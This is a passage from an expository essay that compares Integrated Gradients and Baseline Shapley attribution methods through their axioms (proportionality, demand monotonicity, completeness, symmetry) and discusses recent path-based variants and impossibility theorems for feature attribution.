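IG divides the output between the two features in the ratio 0.9 : 0.3. The Shapley value splits it equally because neither feature can activate the unit alone. On the serial path, both features rise to 0.3, where their sum is 0.6 and the output is still 0. Feature 1 then rises alone and gets all the credit. Only the serial method satisfies the upper bound for feature 2, which is ReLU(0.6 − 1) = 0.

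Truchon and Téjédo (2002), in *Monotonicity and Bounds for Cost Shares under the Path Serial Rule*, note that two ethical principles lead to the serial method for one good. Equal demands get equal shares, and an agent's share does not depend on the size of demands larger than its own. In the example, if x₁ rises from 0.9 to 5, the serial credit to x₂ stays at 0, while IG raises it from 0.05 to 0.24. Protecting agents from the effects of larger demands makes sense when people share a bill, but it's much less convincing for a model. At (5, 0.3), the output would be 0.3 lower without x₂, which an explanation that gives x₂ no credit fails to show.

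The serial method also depends heavily on units. If we record x₂ in units a tenth as large, its value becomes 3 and the model becomes ReLU(x₁ + x₂/10 − 1). x₁ then stops first, at 0.9, when x₁ + x₂/10 is only 0.99 and the output is still 0. Feature 2 then rises alone, so the credits change from (0.2, 0) to (0, 0.2). This rules the method out for features with different units, such as age and income, but not for pixels, which share a scale.

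Truchon and Téjédo study a version that avoids the problem by comparing agents' stand-alone costs instead of their quantities. An agent's stand-alone cost is what its demand would cost without the others. The path then depends on the cost function, so the method is no longer additive. The method also requires every demand to raise the cost on its own, which excludes functions such as x₁x₂.

### Why the axioms conflict

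As in the sketch of Friedman's theorem, an agent's share is a weighted integral of the partial derivative of the cost with respect to that agent's demand. If the cost depends only on x₁, agent 1's share is the whole cost, so the total weight on any interval of x₁ must equal the interval's length.

Suppose agent 1's demand rises from a to b. Under demand monotonicity, the weight below a cannot shrink anywhere, because agent 1 would then pay less when the cost function rises only there. The total weight below a is fixed, so the weight cannot grow anywhere either. The weights below a therefore do not change, and what an agent pays for the first units cannot depend on how many more the agent demands.

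IG breaks this rule because a larger x₁ tilts the whole line from baseline to input. More generally, three pairs of axioms conflict.

1. Proportionality conflicts with the upper bound. In the ReLU example, proportionality gives x₂ a credit of 0.05, but its upper bound is 0.

2. Proportionality conflicts with demand monotonicity. Suppose that the cost rises steeply from 0 to 1 just before the total reaches 1, and is constant elsewhere. Agent 2 demands 1 unit, and agent 1 increases a demand of 1 unit to 2. Proportionality raises agent 1's share from 1/2 to 2/3. But agent 1's second unit comes after the total has reached 1, where the cost no longer rises, so under demand monotonicity the share must stay at 1/2.

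3. Scale invariance conflicts with the upper bound. If the demands are 0.01 and 1, the upper bound requires agent 1 to pay nothing for costs that arise after the total has reached 0.02. The path must therefore complete x₁ while x₂ has hardly moved. If the demands are 1 and 0.01, it must complete x₂ while x₁ has hardly moved. Scale invariance requires the same path, stretched to fit, in both cases.

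Any three of the four axioms include one of these incompatible pairs, so at most two can hold together. Similar reasoning shows what the remaining pairs allow when there are two agents.

The upper bound requires agent 1's quantity to reach x₁ by the time the total is 2x₁. Demand monotonicity extends this to every smaller quantity, so agent 1's quantity can rise only while it is at least as large as agent 2's. The same holds for agent 2, so a quantity that fell behind before reaching its demand could never rise again. The two must therefore rise together until the smaller demand is met, which is the serial path.

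If scale invariance replaces the upper bound, only the fraction of its move that each feature has completed matters. Demand monotonicity then requires x₂ to have the same distribution of values at every stage of x₁'s move, and x₁ to have the same distribution at every stage of x₂'s move. If x₁ started to move when x₂ was halfway on some paths, x₁ would be at 0 less often during the second half of x₂'s move than during the first, which violates this requirement. So each feature moves only while the other is at one of its endpoints. The method is therefore a weighted average over the orders in which the features can move, and symmetry makes the weights equal.

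### When a larger input gets less credit

As Sundararajan and Najmi state it for models, demand monotonicity means that if a function is non-decreasing in a feature, raising that feature's input value with everything else fixed should not lower the feature's attribution.

IG violates the axiom on min(x₁, x₂), which equals x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and so needs only one ReLU. With a baseline of (0,0) and x₂ held at 1, raising x₁ from 0.9 to 1.1 raises the output from 0.9 to 1 but lowers x₁'s attribution from 0.9 to 0. This happens because IG attributes the whole output to the feature that is smaller along the line from the baseline, which is x₁ for the first input and x₂ for the second. The Shapley value instead raises x₁'s attribution from 0.45 to 0.5.

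The failure can also occur in functions without a kink. The polynomial 2x₁x₂ − x₁²x₂ is non-decreasing in both features on the unit square. As x₁ rises from 0.75 to 1 with x₂ = 1, the output rises from 0.94 to 1, but IG's credit to x₁ falls from 0.375 to 0.333. A small increase in x₁ raises this function's output less when x₁ is larger and more when x₂ is larger. When the input value of x₁ grows, the straight-line path reaches each earlier value of x₁ at a smaller x₂, so IG gives less credit for the first part of the rise.

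One possible defense of IG's result on the minimum is that only the smaller feature limits the output. Sundararajan and Najmi find this reading reasonable at (5, 1), where IG gives all the credit to x₂. They report Shapley credits of 2.5 and −1.5 for the same input, and interpret them as x₁ pushing the minimum up and x₂ pushing it down. Those numbers are wrong, because the minimum is 0 if either feature is at its baseline, so their own formula gives each feature 1/2.

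Suppose a bank's lending limit is the smaller of two limits, one based on income and the other on collateral. After a small pay rise, the share attributed to an applicant's income could fall from the whole amount to nothing. This would be a sensible way to show which limit applies, but it is hard to accept as a measure of how much income contributed, because the applicant earns more and the bank lends more.

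The sudden drop is another example of the jumps that Lundstrom and colleagues found at ties. Moving x₁ from 0.999 to 1.001 changes its credit by 0.999, and smaller steps across 1 still change it by about 1, so IG's attributions are not Lipschitz continuous in the input.

For smoother models they give a bound. Suppose that the size of ∂F/∂xᵢ never exceeds M, the gradient is Lipschitz with constant L, and the feature's range has width w. Then the attribution to feature i is Lipschitz with constant at most

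M + wL/2.

The first term comes from the change in the feature's displacement from the baseline. The second comes from the tilting of the line, which moves the line's midpoint half as far as the input moves.

The guarantee can be weak. If we replace the ReLU in the minimum with softplus at α = 100 and let both features range from 0 to 2, then M = 1 and L = 50, so the constant is 51. Near (1,1), the credit to x₁ actually falls by about 12 per unit of x₁, so smoothing the kink turns the jump into a steep slope but doesn't restore demand monotonicity.

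The Shapley value is more stable. Each of its credits is an average of differences between two values of F, so if F is Lipschitz with constant K, the credits are Lipschitz with constant at most 2K, even if F has kinks. This helps when people compare explanations for similar inputs.

*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) tests the two methods on simulated tabular data. The researchers generated 10,000 samples from an additive model, for which the methods agree exactly, and fitted ReLU networks to them. On 100 random inputs, the methods differed slightly because the fitted networks were not exactly additive. In a model with interactions, including a max, the differences were larger for some features, but the researchers still judged them modest. They recommend the Shapley value because it also works for decision trees,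 whose outputs change in jumps. The random inputs show typical differences but are a poor test of what happens near a tie.

### A uniqueness theorem for the Shapley value

Many methods for explaining models are called Shapley values, and they differ in how they represent a missing feature. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the classical theorem therefore doesn't determine which one to use. They propose the version with a baseline, Baseline Shapley, and state a theorem that it is the only attribution method that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry, affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity.

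The theorem as printed omits completeness, which the cost-sharing result behind it includes. Without completeness, a method that assigns zero to every feature would also qualify. The proof also relies on the false reduction of models to cost sharing, which Lundstrom and colleagues repair with non-decreasing positivity (NDP).

For polynomial models, the extra axiom is unnecessary, because demand monotonicity supplies it.

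1. A feature with the same value in the baseline and the input gets zero. The rescaling argument for multilinear functions also works for polynomials, except that doubling the feature's scale now divides a term that contains xᵢᵏ by 2ᵏ.

2. Now raise the feature from its baseline value to its input value. If the model is non-decreasing in the feature, demand monotonicity ensures that the attribution, which starts at zero, does not fall. It is therefore non-negative, as NDP requires. If the input value is below the baseline value, ASI lets us reverse the feature first.

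The method is then an average over monotone paths. ASI and demand monotonicity reduce it to an average over orders, and symmetry makes the weights equal. The 2020 conclusion was therefore correct for polynomials once we include completeness, although the argument for it was incorrect. The same is true of the companion theorem about IG and proportionality.

The two repaired theorems reduce the choice between IG and the Shapley value to a choice between two axioms. Both methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry, ASI and NDP. Adding proportionality to these six singles out IG, and adding demand monotonicity instead singles out the Shapley value. The average of the two methods satisfies the six shared axioms but neither proportionality nor demand monotonicity.

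### Recent methods that leave the straight line

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 still add up derivatives along a path, but change the path or how they divide the credit. Their designers usually want explanations that are less noisy or that reflect the structure of the data. They often defend the methods with the 2017 axioms, though some of those axioms no longer hold after the changes.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a path that builds up an image from its broad structure to its fine detail. The method treats the difference between input and baseline as a matrix and uses singular value decomposition to write it as a sum of simple patterns. The path adds these patterns from strongest to weakest, with some overlap between successive ones. The path depends only on the input and the baseline, so the method satisfies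 completeness, linearity and dummy, as any path method does.

The paper states that the method preserves all of IG's axiomatic guarantees, but it proves a different kind of symmetry. If a quarter turn or a reflection of the image never changes the model's output, then turning or reflecting the input and baseline does the same to the attributions. This does not ensure equal credit for two interchangeable pixels. Consider a black baseline and an image of four pixels, with values 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. After the path has added the whole first pattern and none of the second, the values are about

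| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 1.17 | 0.72 |
| Bottom | 0.72 | 0.45 |

The two top pixels both go from 0 to 1, but they have different values on the way. If the model multiplies them, the left pixel gets a credit of 0.28 and the right one 0.72, whereas symmetry requires 1/2 each. The bottom right pixel is black in both baseline and input, yet it brightens and darkens again. If the model multiplies it by the pixel above, its credit is −0.22, which violates NDP. (These figures are for patterns that do not overlap. With the overlap that Kim and colleagues recommend, the top left pixel still reaches 1.16.)

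Kim and colleagues report cleaner attribution maps and better scores than other path methods. They acknowledge that their path's mathematical optimality does not make the resulting explanations faithful to the model, and that the same is true of IG's straight line.

In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) deliberately give up the dummy axiom so that their method, Causal IG, can credit a gene that regulates other genes, even if the model reads only the regulated genes. The user supplies a graph of which features cause which, and a second model learns to predict each feature from its causes. The inputs still move along the straight line, so the method evaluates the original model at the same points as IG. It then passes part of each feature's credit back to that feature's causes.

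Suppose the model is F = x₂, both features go from 0 to 1, and the second model predicts x₂ as 0.8x₁. IG gives (0, 1), but causal IG gives (0.8, 0.2). Causal IG therefore violates dummy, because it gives credit to x₁, which F doesn't depend on. Every path method satisfies dummy, so causal IG is not a path method in the usual sense, although the paper describes it as one. Symmetry holds only if interchangeable features also have the same causes and effects in the graph and the learned relationships are the same for both.

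Completeness does not determine how far back to pass the credit. Suppose x₁ fully determines x₂, x₂ fully determines x₃, and the model reads only x₃. Passing all the credit back one step to x₂ satisfies completeness, and so does passing it all back two steps to x₁.

On synthetic data with known causes, causal IG was about as accurate as a causal version of the Shapley value and ran much faster. Giving up the dummy axiom can therefore be worthwhile for biologists looking for regulators. It would be dangerous in an audit because, as Sundararajan and Najmi warn, a method without dummy can suggest that a model uses a prohibited feature when it does not. They trained a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features, and a Shapley method based on conditional expectations still gave those seven non-zero credit.

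Graph-based IG gives up completeness. It explains models whose data form a network of nodes, such as papers linked by citations. Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, argue that a straight line between two nodes' features ignores the links. Their method adds up the attributions along all the shortest routes through the network from a baseline node to the node being explained. They replace completeness with path-wise completeness, under which the total attribution equals the sum of the output changes along the routes. All the routes have the same endpoints, so with two routes the attributions total twice the actual change in output. Averaging over the routes would avoid this.

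Even the weaker axiom holds only for integrals, but the method uses sums over a few nodes. If the model is x² and the nodes along a single route have the values 0, 1 and 2, the output rises by 4, but multiplying each step by the derivative at its start gives 0 + 2 = 2. The printed formula also divides by the length of the route, but the proof of path-wise completeness leaves out this division. The method also violates the symmetry axiom used for IG, although the paper states that symmetry holds immediately. If the nodes have features (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), and the model is x₁x₂, all the credit goes to x₂.

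Salek and Enguehard propose an additional axiom for their geodesic version of IG, which they call no-cancellation completeness. It requires the absolute values of the attributions to add up to the absolute change in output:

|A₁| + … + |Aₙ| = |F(x) − F(x′)|.

They state a theorem that, under a metric derived from the model, a path satisfies this axiom if and only if it is the geodesic. But for F = x₁ − x₂ from (0,0) to (1,1), every path gives attributions of 1 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 2, but the output does not change, so no path satisfies the axiom.

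Given ordinary completeness, the new axiom amounts to forbidding attributions with opposite signs. This is unreasonable because if an applicant's income raises a credit score and debts lower it by the same amount, an explanation should show both effects. Even where the axiom can hold, it may not narrow the choice of path much. For example, every monotone path from (0,0) to (1,1) satisfies it for the function x₁x₂.

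*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) separates the choice of path from the division of credit. Once a path is given, the paper's axioms single out the usual path integral as the way to divide credit. The path comes from a generative model that learns to transform a distribution of reference points into the data distribution. The uniqueness theorem holds for any smooth path, so the reason to prefer one path comes from the generative model rather than the axioms.

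## From uniqueness to a reason for preferring the method

Attribution methods often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A uniqueness theorem seems to offer a way to choose, but it recommends nothing by itself. The recommendation comes from an argument like this:

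1. A good attribution method satisfies every axiom on a certain list.
2. IG is the only method that satisfies them all.
3. Therefore, IG is the method to use.

The corrected theorems prove that IG is the only method satisfying their axioms, at least for the functions they cover. The dispute is about whether a good method has to satisfy the axioms, and more mathematics can't settle it. Endriss and Schmidtlein point out that the case for an axiom has to come from outside the formal system, from philosophy, ethics or common sense.

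The argument also depends on the axioms being requirements, not just desirable properties. Demand monotonicity is desirable too, and IG fails it. If all these properties are only desirable, different methods can have different ones, and a uniqueness theorem doesn't show which matter more. It also doesn't show how badly the other methods fail. For instance, the average of the two stretched curves misses the larger investor's proportional share by less than 1%.

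### Comparing the axiom sets

The table lists the axiom sets that single out IG, with the corrections from earlier sections.

| Axioms | Path assumed or derived? | What rules out the Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetry and ASI, for methods that use one monotone path | One monotone path assumed, straightness derived | The restriction to one path |
| Linearity, completeness, ASI, NDP, proportionality | Derived | Proportionality |
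| Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | Derived | Symmetric monotonicity |
| Linearity, the monomial rule, a continuity condition | Derived | The monomial rule |
| Linearity, completeness, dummy, NDP in every basis, the same paths in every basis | Average of paths derived, same paths across bases assumed | The same paths in every basis |

In each row, the Shapley value satisfies everything except the entry in the last column. Someone choosing between IG and the Shapley value therefore has to judge only that entry, which doesn't require a uniqueness theorem. For example, someone who cares about proportionality can base a preference for IG on how the two methods divide the investors' return.

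Uniqueness means that no other method satisfies the same list of axioms. This is mainly useful to people who design methods, because any method whose attributions differ from IG's must violate at least one axiom in every row.

### Several routes to one formula

The best general argument for IG is that several sets of axioms lead to it. Sarpong and Commey write that this strengthens the case for IG as a canonical member of the path family. This agreement would be strong evidence if researchers had started from unrelated principles without knowing which formula they would lead to.

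It is not surprising that these axiom sets all lead to the same formula, because the formula dates from 1974 and the researchers were looking for axioms that would single it out. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list nine papers that characterize the Aumann-Shapley method or analyse it axiomatically, some of them based on other ideas, such as how shares should change when agents merge or split. Their own theorems also build on earlier work. The one about proportionality adapts a result by Friedman and Moulin, and the one about symmetric monotonicity adapts a result by Young.

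All five sets also require linearity and completeness, directly or indirectly. Linearity is either an axiom or follows because every path method has it. The monomial set doesn't list completeness but implies it, because the exponent shares of each monomial add up to one, and linearity and continuity extend this to other functions. If there is no good reason to require linearity or completeness, all five arguments fail.

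If someone already accepts linearity, completeness, dummy and NDP for analytic functions, adding symmetric monotonicity leaves only IG. So does adding the monomial rule, or adding proportionality and ASI together. Since IG satisfies all of these conditions, each of the three additions implies the other two given those four axioms, so they express the same commitment.

Having several equivalent statements can still help, because a reader who sees no reason to apply proportionality to age and income may be persuaded by Chen's example of overdue debts. But the equivalence can also weaken the case for IG, because a convincing counterexample to one statement is a counterexample to all of them. In the guarantor example, symmetric monotonicity requires different credits for two models that agree on every real applicant. Anyone who finds this unacceptable must also reject proportionality or ASI (or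 one of the four shared axioms), although neither proportionality nor ASI is about yes-or-no features.

Counting axiom sets does not favour IG over the Shapley value either, because the Shapley value also has several characterizations. These include the original from 1953, Young's with strong monotonicity, one with demand monotonicity, and the rule that divides every pure interaction equally.

### Do the theorems fix the path in advance?

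In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey qualify their favourable comment about IG, writing that "each characterization fixes the attribution class and the path in advance". If this were true of the path, the theorems would assume most of what they are meant to prove.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive the straight-line path rather than assume it. They define attribution methods broadly enough to include the plain gradient, which ignores the baseline. Their theorems about proportionality, symmetric monotonicity and monomials apply to every such method for the functions they cover, and the straight line appears only in the conclusion. Only the theorem about symmetry and ASI is restricted to path methods, and it allows any monotone path before the axioms force the path to be straight.

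The survey is right that the theorems fix the class of methods, and this excludes some reasonable answers. For x₁x₂ from (0,0) to (1,1), one could attribute the whole increase to the pair of features and none of it to either feature alone. A method that must return one number per feature can't give this answer, so it has to divide the increase between the two features. Methods that attribute to pairs exist, and the theorems give no reason to prefer IG to them.

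Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report theirs. That conclusion doesn't depend on the remark about paths. The theorems replace an assumption about a path with assumptions about attributions, which are easier to judge. Most people have no opinion about whether a path through the space of images should be straight, but many can say whether two investors who put in the same amount should get the same return.

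### The free baseline

Every theorem takes the baseline as given, but the choice of baseline can affect the attributions more than the choice of method. For x₁x₂ at the input (1,1), moving the baseline from (0,0) to (1,0) changes IG's attributions from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1). The Shapley value gives the same attributions as IG for both baselines.

The effect can be large in real networks too. According to Sarpong and Commey, earlier research found that changing IG's baseline from zeros to the average input can reverse the sign of the attribution for most features.

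The axioms make some baselines unsuitable, because a feature with the same value in the input and the baseline gets zero credit. If a network recognizes crows by their black feathers, a black baseline gives no credit to any completely black pixel. Requiring the model's score to be zero at the baseline can still leave more than one choice. For example, x₁x₂ is zero at both (0,0) and (1,0).

Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the training data. If the baselines (0,0) and (1,0) are equally likely, the attributions for x₁x₂ at the input (1,1) are (1/4, 3/4). This method doesn't require choosing a single baseline, but someone must still choose the distribution.

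Sarpong and Commey reply that different baselines correspond to different questions, so the attributions should differ. In their view, dependence on the baseline is a fault only if researchers don't state the baseline or present the attribution as canonical. This is a good answer when the question already includes a comparison. A rejected applicant may want to know what separates her from a typical approved applicant, and a sales team may want to know what changed since last month. It is less helpful for a photograph, where nobody has asked for a comparison with a black image. The theorems support using IG once someone has chosen a baseline, but they don't show that the resulting heat map is the correct one.

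### Should attributions have to add up?

In cost sharing, completeness ensures that the participants' payments cover the whole cost. That reason doesn't apply to a model's output. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn instead defend completeness because it gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. An attribution of 0.2 means that the feature accounts for 0.2 units of the change in output. Without completeness, the attributions might only rank the features.

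*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness "overly restrictive" and keeps only linearity from the earlier axioms. It also rejects sensitivity, which requires a feature to get some credit if the baseline and input differ only in that feature and have different outputs. One of its arguments is that completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. The contradiction could come from constant functions. If the attributions must add up to F(x), then those for F = 1 must add up to 1, but the dummy axiom makes them all zero. A baseline removes the problem, because a constant function has the same value at the baseline and the input. The contradiction is therefore a reason to use a baseline and does not require IG's users to give up completeness.

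The paper instead starts with functions simple enough to explain with confidence. It uses indicator functions, which are 1 inside some region and 0 outside it, and adds up their attributions to explain other models. As in the monomial theorem, the main choice is how to explain the building blocks, and linearity extends that choice to other models.

Completeness also separates IG from the gradient, which satisfies the other axioms in Samet and Tauman's theorem. The gradient assigns zero credit where a function has levelled off. That is a fault if the user wants to know why the output rose, but it is correct if they want to know what a small change to the input would do now.

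### What the attributions are for

None of the axioms mentions a task, though people use attributions to decide which features to change, to find features that a model should not be using, and to choose criteria for clinical trials. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether attributions contain the information these tasks require. They prove that methods satisfying two common axioms can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to changes near the input.

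An example with one feature shows why. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the models |x − 1/2| and −|x − 1/2| each have the same value at both points, so every method that satisfies completeness gives x zero credit in both models. Yet near the input, the first model has a slope of 1 and the second has a slope of −1. Conversely, |x − 1/2| and x − 1/2 are identical for all x above 1/2, but their attributions are 0 and 1. All three models are small ReLU networks.

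The general result works in the same way. For any model behaviour near the input and any number, there is a model that behaves that way near the input and for which the feature's attribution equals that number. The proof keeps the model unchanged near the input and changes it further away until the attribution has the desired value. The proof requires a baseline outside the neighbourhood of interest and a class of models that includes the modified functions, as ReLU networks do.

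Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence in terms of hypothesis tests. A user wants to decide between two descriptions of the model, for example that the output rises with income near the applicant's value or that it falls. The user sees only the attribution and may also toss a coin. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it when the second is true, each in the worst case over the models that fit. For every complete and linear method,

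specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A user who ignores the attribution and rejects the first description with some fixed probability gets a sum of exactly 1.

"Linear" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in the theory of IG: when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature must get the same attribution as it would for its own function alone. Completeness, dummy and ordinary linearity together imply this condition. The theorem therefore covers IG, the Shapley value and every average of path methods, and gives no reason to choose among them.

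Sarpong and Commey say the result shows that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata. That is misleading, because IG satisfies the two axioms in the theorem. The theorem limits the conclusions that a user can draw from the attributions.

Such conclusions are common. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. The model |x − 1/2| shows that a feature can have a value of zero and still affect the output.

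### Gradients, averages and experiments

Gradients can do better when the question is local enough. Bilodeau and colleagues state that, in a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient always distinguishes models that barely respond to a feature from models that clearly respond. This requires a limit on how fast the gradient can change, which their statement leaves out. Without one, a model could be flat at the input and rise steeply just inside the edge of any neighbourhood, however small. With such a limit, the claim is correct, and IG still fails if the baseline is far enough away for the model to bend between the baseline and the input.

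A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often attributions mislead. For a simple family of models, ax² − x with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues state that a complete method's attribution at x = 1 has a different sign from the slope 25% to 50% of the time. The rate depends on the baseline. If the method averages over the baselines −0.9 and 0.9, the attribution is 0.19a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. The signs differ when *a* is between 0.5 and 5.26, which happens 31% of the time. With 0.9 as the only baseline, which the stated conditions also allow, the attribution is 0.19a − 0.1 and the signs differ less than 1% of the time.

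The experiments are better evidence about actual networks. Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets, including ones on credit approval and the age of abalone, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, and computed attributions for 20 test examples. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. In the recourse task, they used the attribution to predict whether raising or lowering the feature would give a higher output. In the spurious-features task, they used it to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

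IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. IG did somewhat worse with a baseline of zeros than with each feature's minimum as the baseline, but it was often close to guessing with either. On tabular data, three local methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME) sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing, so the failure there is not specific to methods that satisfy completeness.

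IG explains the whole change from the baseline, and its attributions are exact for that purpose, whereas these tasks concern small changes near the input. But the results were similar when features moved by up to half their range, so the problem isn't limited to tiny changes. Many users also want to know what would happen if a feature changed.

### Ways around the theorem

Knowing more about the model can make attributions informative. Suppose a user knows that the output responds to income in only one direction throughout the box between baseline and input, but doesn't know which direction. By NDP, linearity and dummy, income cannot get positive credit per dollar of change if the output never rises with income. So if that credit is positive, the output never falls as income rises. The two conditions in the impossibility theorem don't justify this inference, because the five-segment path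 satisfies both but can give a feature negative credit when the output never falls as the feature rises. NDP therefore has a practical use, although it supports IG and the Shapley value equally.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then testing the model directly. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature itself, and the user wants to know whether the output changes by 0.01 when the feature increases by up to 0.05. If it does, the output must differ from its original value over a stretch at least 0.01 long. A randomly chosen point in that range therefore has at least a 20% chance of revealing the change, and 11 points have at least a 91% chance. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, they estimate about 20,000 evaluations for a success rate above 90% with no false alarms,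 far more than IG needs.

A third option is to use a method to which the theorem doesn't apply. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns scores for the parts of a language model by keeping some parts switched on and others off. The masks that do this depend only on how the scores compare with each other, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. Their sum therefore has no meaning, and the method isn't complete. It isn't linear in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense either. With a single part there is nothing to compare, so its score stays at zero, and linearity would then require zero scores for every part of any additive model. Showing that the scores are reliable would still take a separate proof or tests on the task.

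Even a perfectly informative attribution would describe only one model. If two features are always equal in the training data, the models F = x₁ and F = x₂ fit the data equally well, but IG from (0,0) to (1,1) gives (1,0) for the first and (0,1) for the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in Lean, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear. "Complete" here describes the ranking, not a sum of attributions. IG is faithful to each model in the example, so it can't give a stable answer about which feature matters in the data.

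### Choosing axioms for a context

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist, and cite Friedman and Moulin's proof that no cost-sharing method has every desirable property. They take the axioms that single out IG in their theorems to indicate contexts in which it is preferable, and think other properties may favour other methods elsewhere.

With this change, the argument from uniqueness claims that an attribution for a particular purpose must satisfy the axioms, rather than that every good attribution does. This claim is easier to defend, but it requires all the axioms in a set to suit the same context. That is a problem for the set with proportionality and ASI, because each of these axioms has the least support in the contexts that best support the other. Proportionality is most convincing when the features are parts of one quantity, and ASI is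 most convincing when they have different units.

Symmetric monotonicity avoids this difficulty because its theorem needs no separate axiom about units. It suits features that share a unit and can take intermediate values, such as amounts of money in different accounts. If the features are yes-or-no answers, or if a user wants explanations that change little between similar inputs, the Shapley value may be better.

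Economists who specialize in the axiomatic method also make limited claims for uniqueness. In a 2001 study of the method, Thomson stresses that each axiomatic study should be viewed as part of a wider programme. According to Endriss and Schmidtlein's summary, Thomson advises researchers to start from the properties they consider important, not from the wish for a neat characterization of a particular mechanism. Most of the work on IG started from the method and then moved to the axioms.

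Thomson explains in an interview, *William Thomson* (Chun and Chambers, 2021), that when axioms are compatible, researchers usually describe all the rules that satisfy them. A characterization of a single rule is the case in which only one rule does. By this standard, the theorem that narrows the choice to all averages of monotone path methods is as much a result as the theorems that narrow it to IG. It is also more useful to someone who accepts only linearity, completeness, dummy and NDP, because it describes the methods they still have to choose among.

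Thomson also suggests testing an axiom by whether an ordinary person could understand the idea behind it and, at least in some circumstances, endorse it. Completeness, dummy and NDP pass easily, and so does proportionality when the features are investments. Symmetric monotonicity is harder to explain because it compares slopes at every point of a box, but the example of overdue debts makes it understandable. The continuity condition in the monomial theorem fails. Thomson accepts such technical axioms as temporary aids that later work may remove, and NDP can already replace this one.
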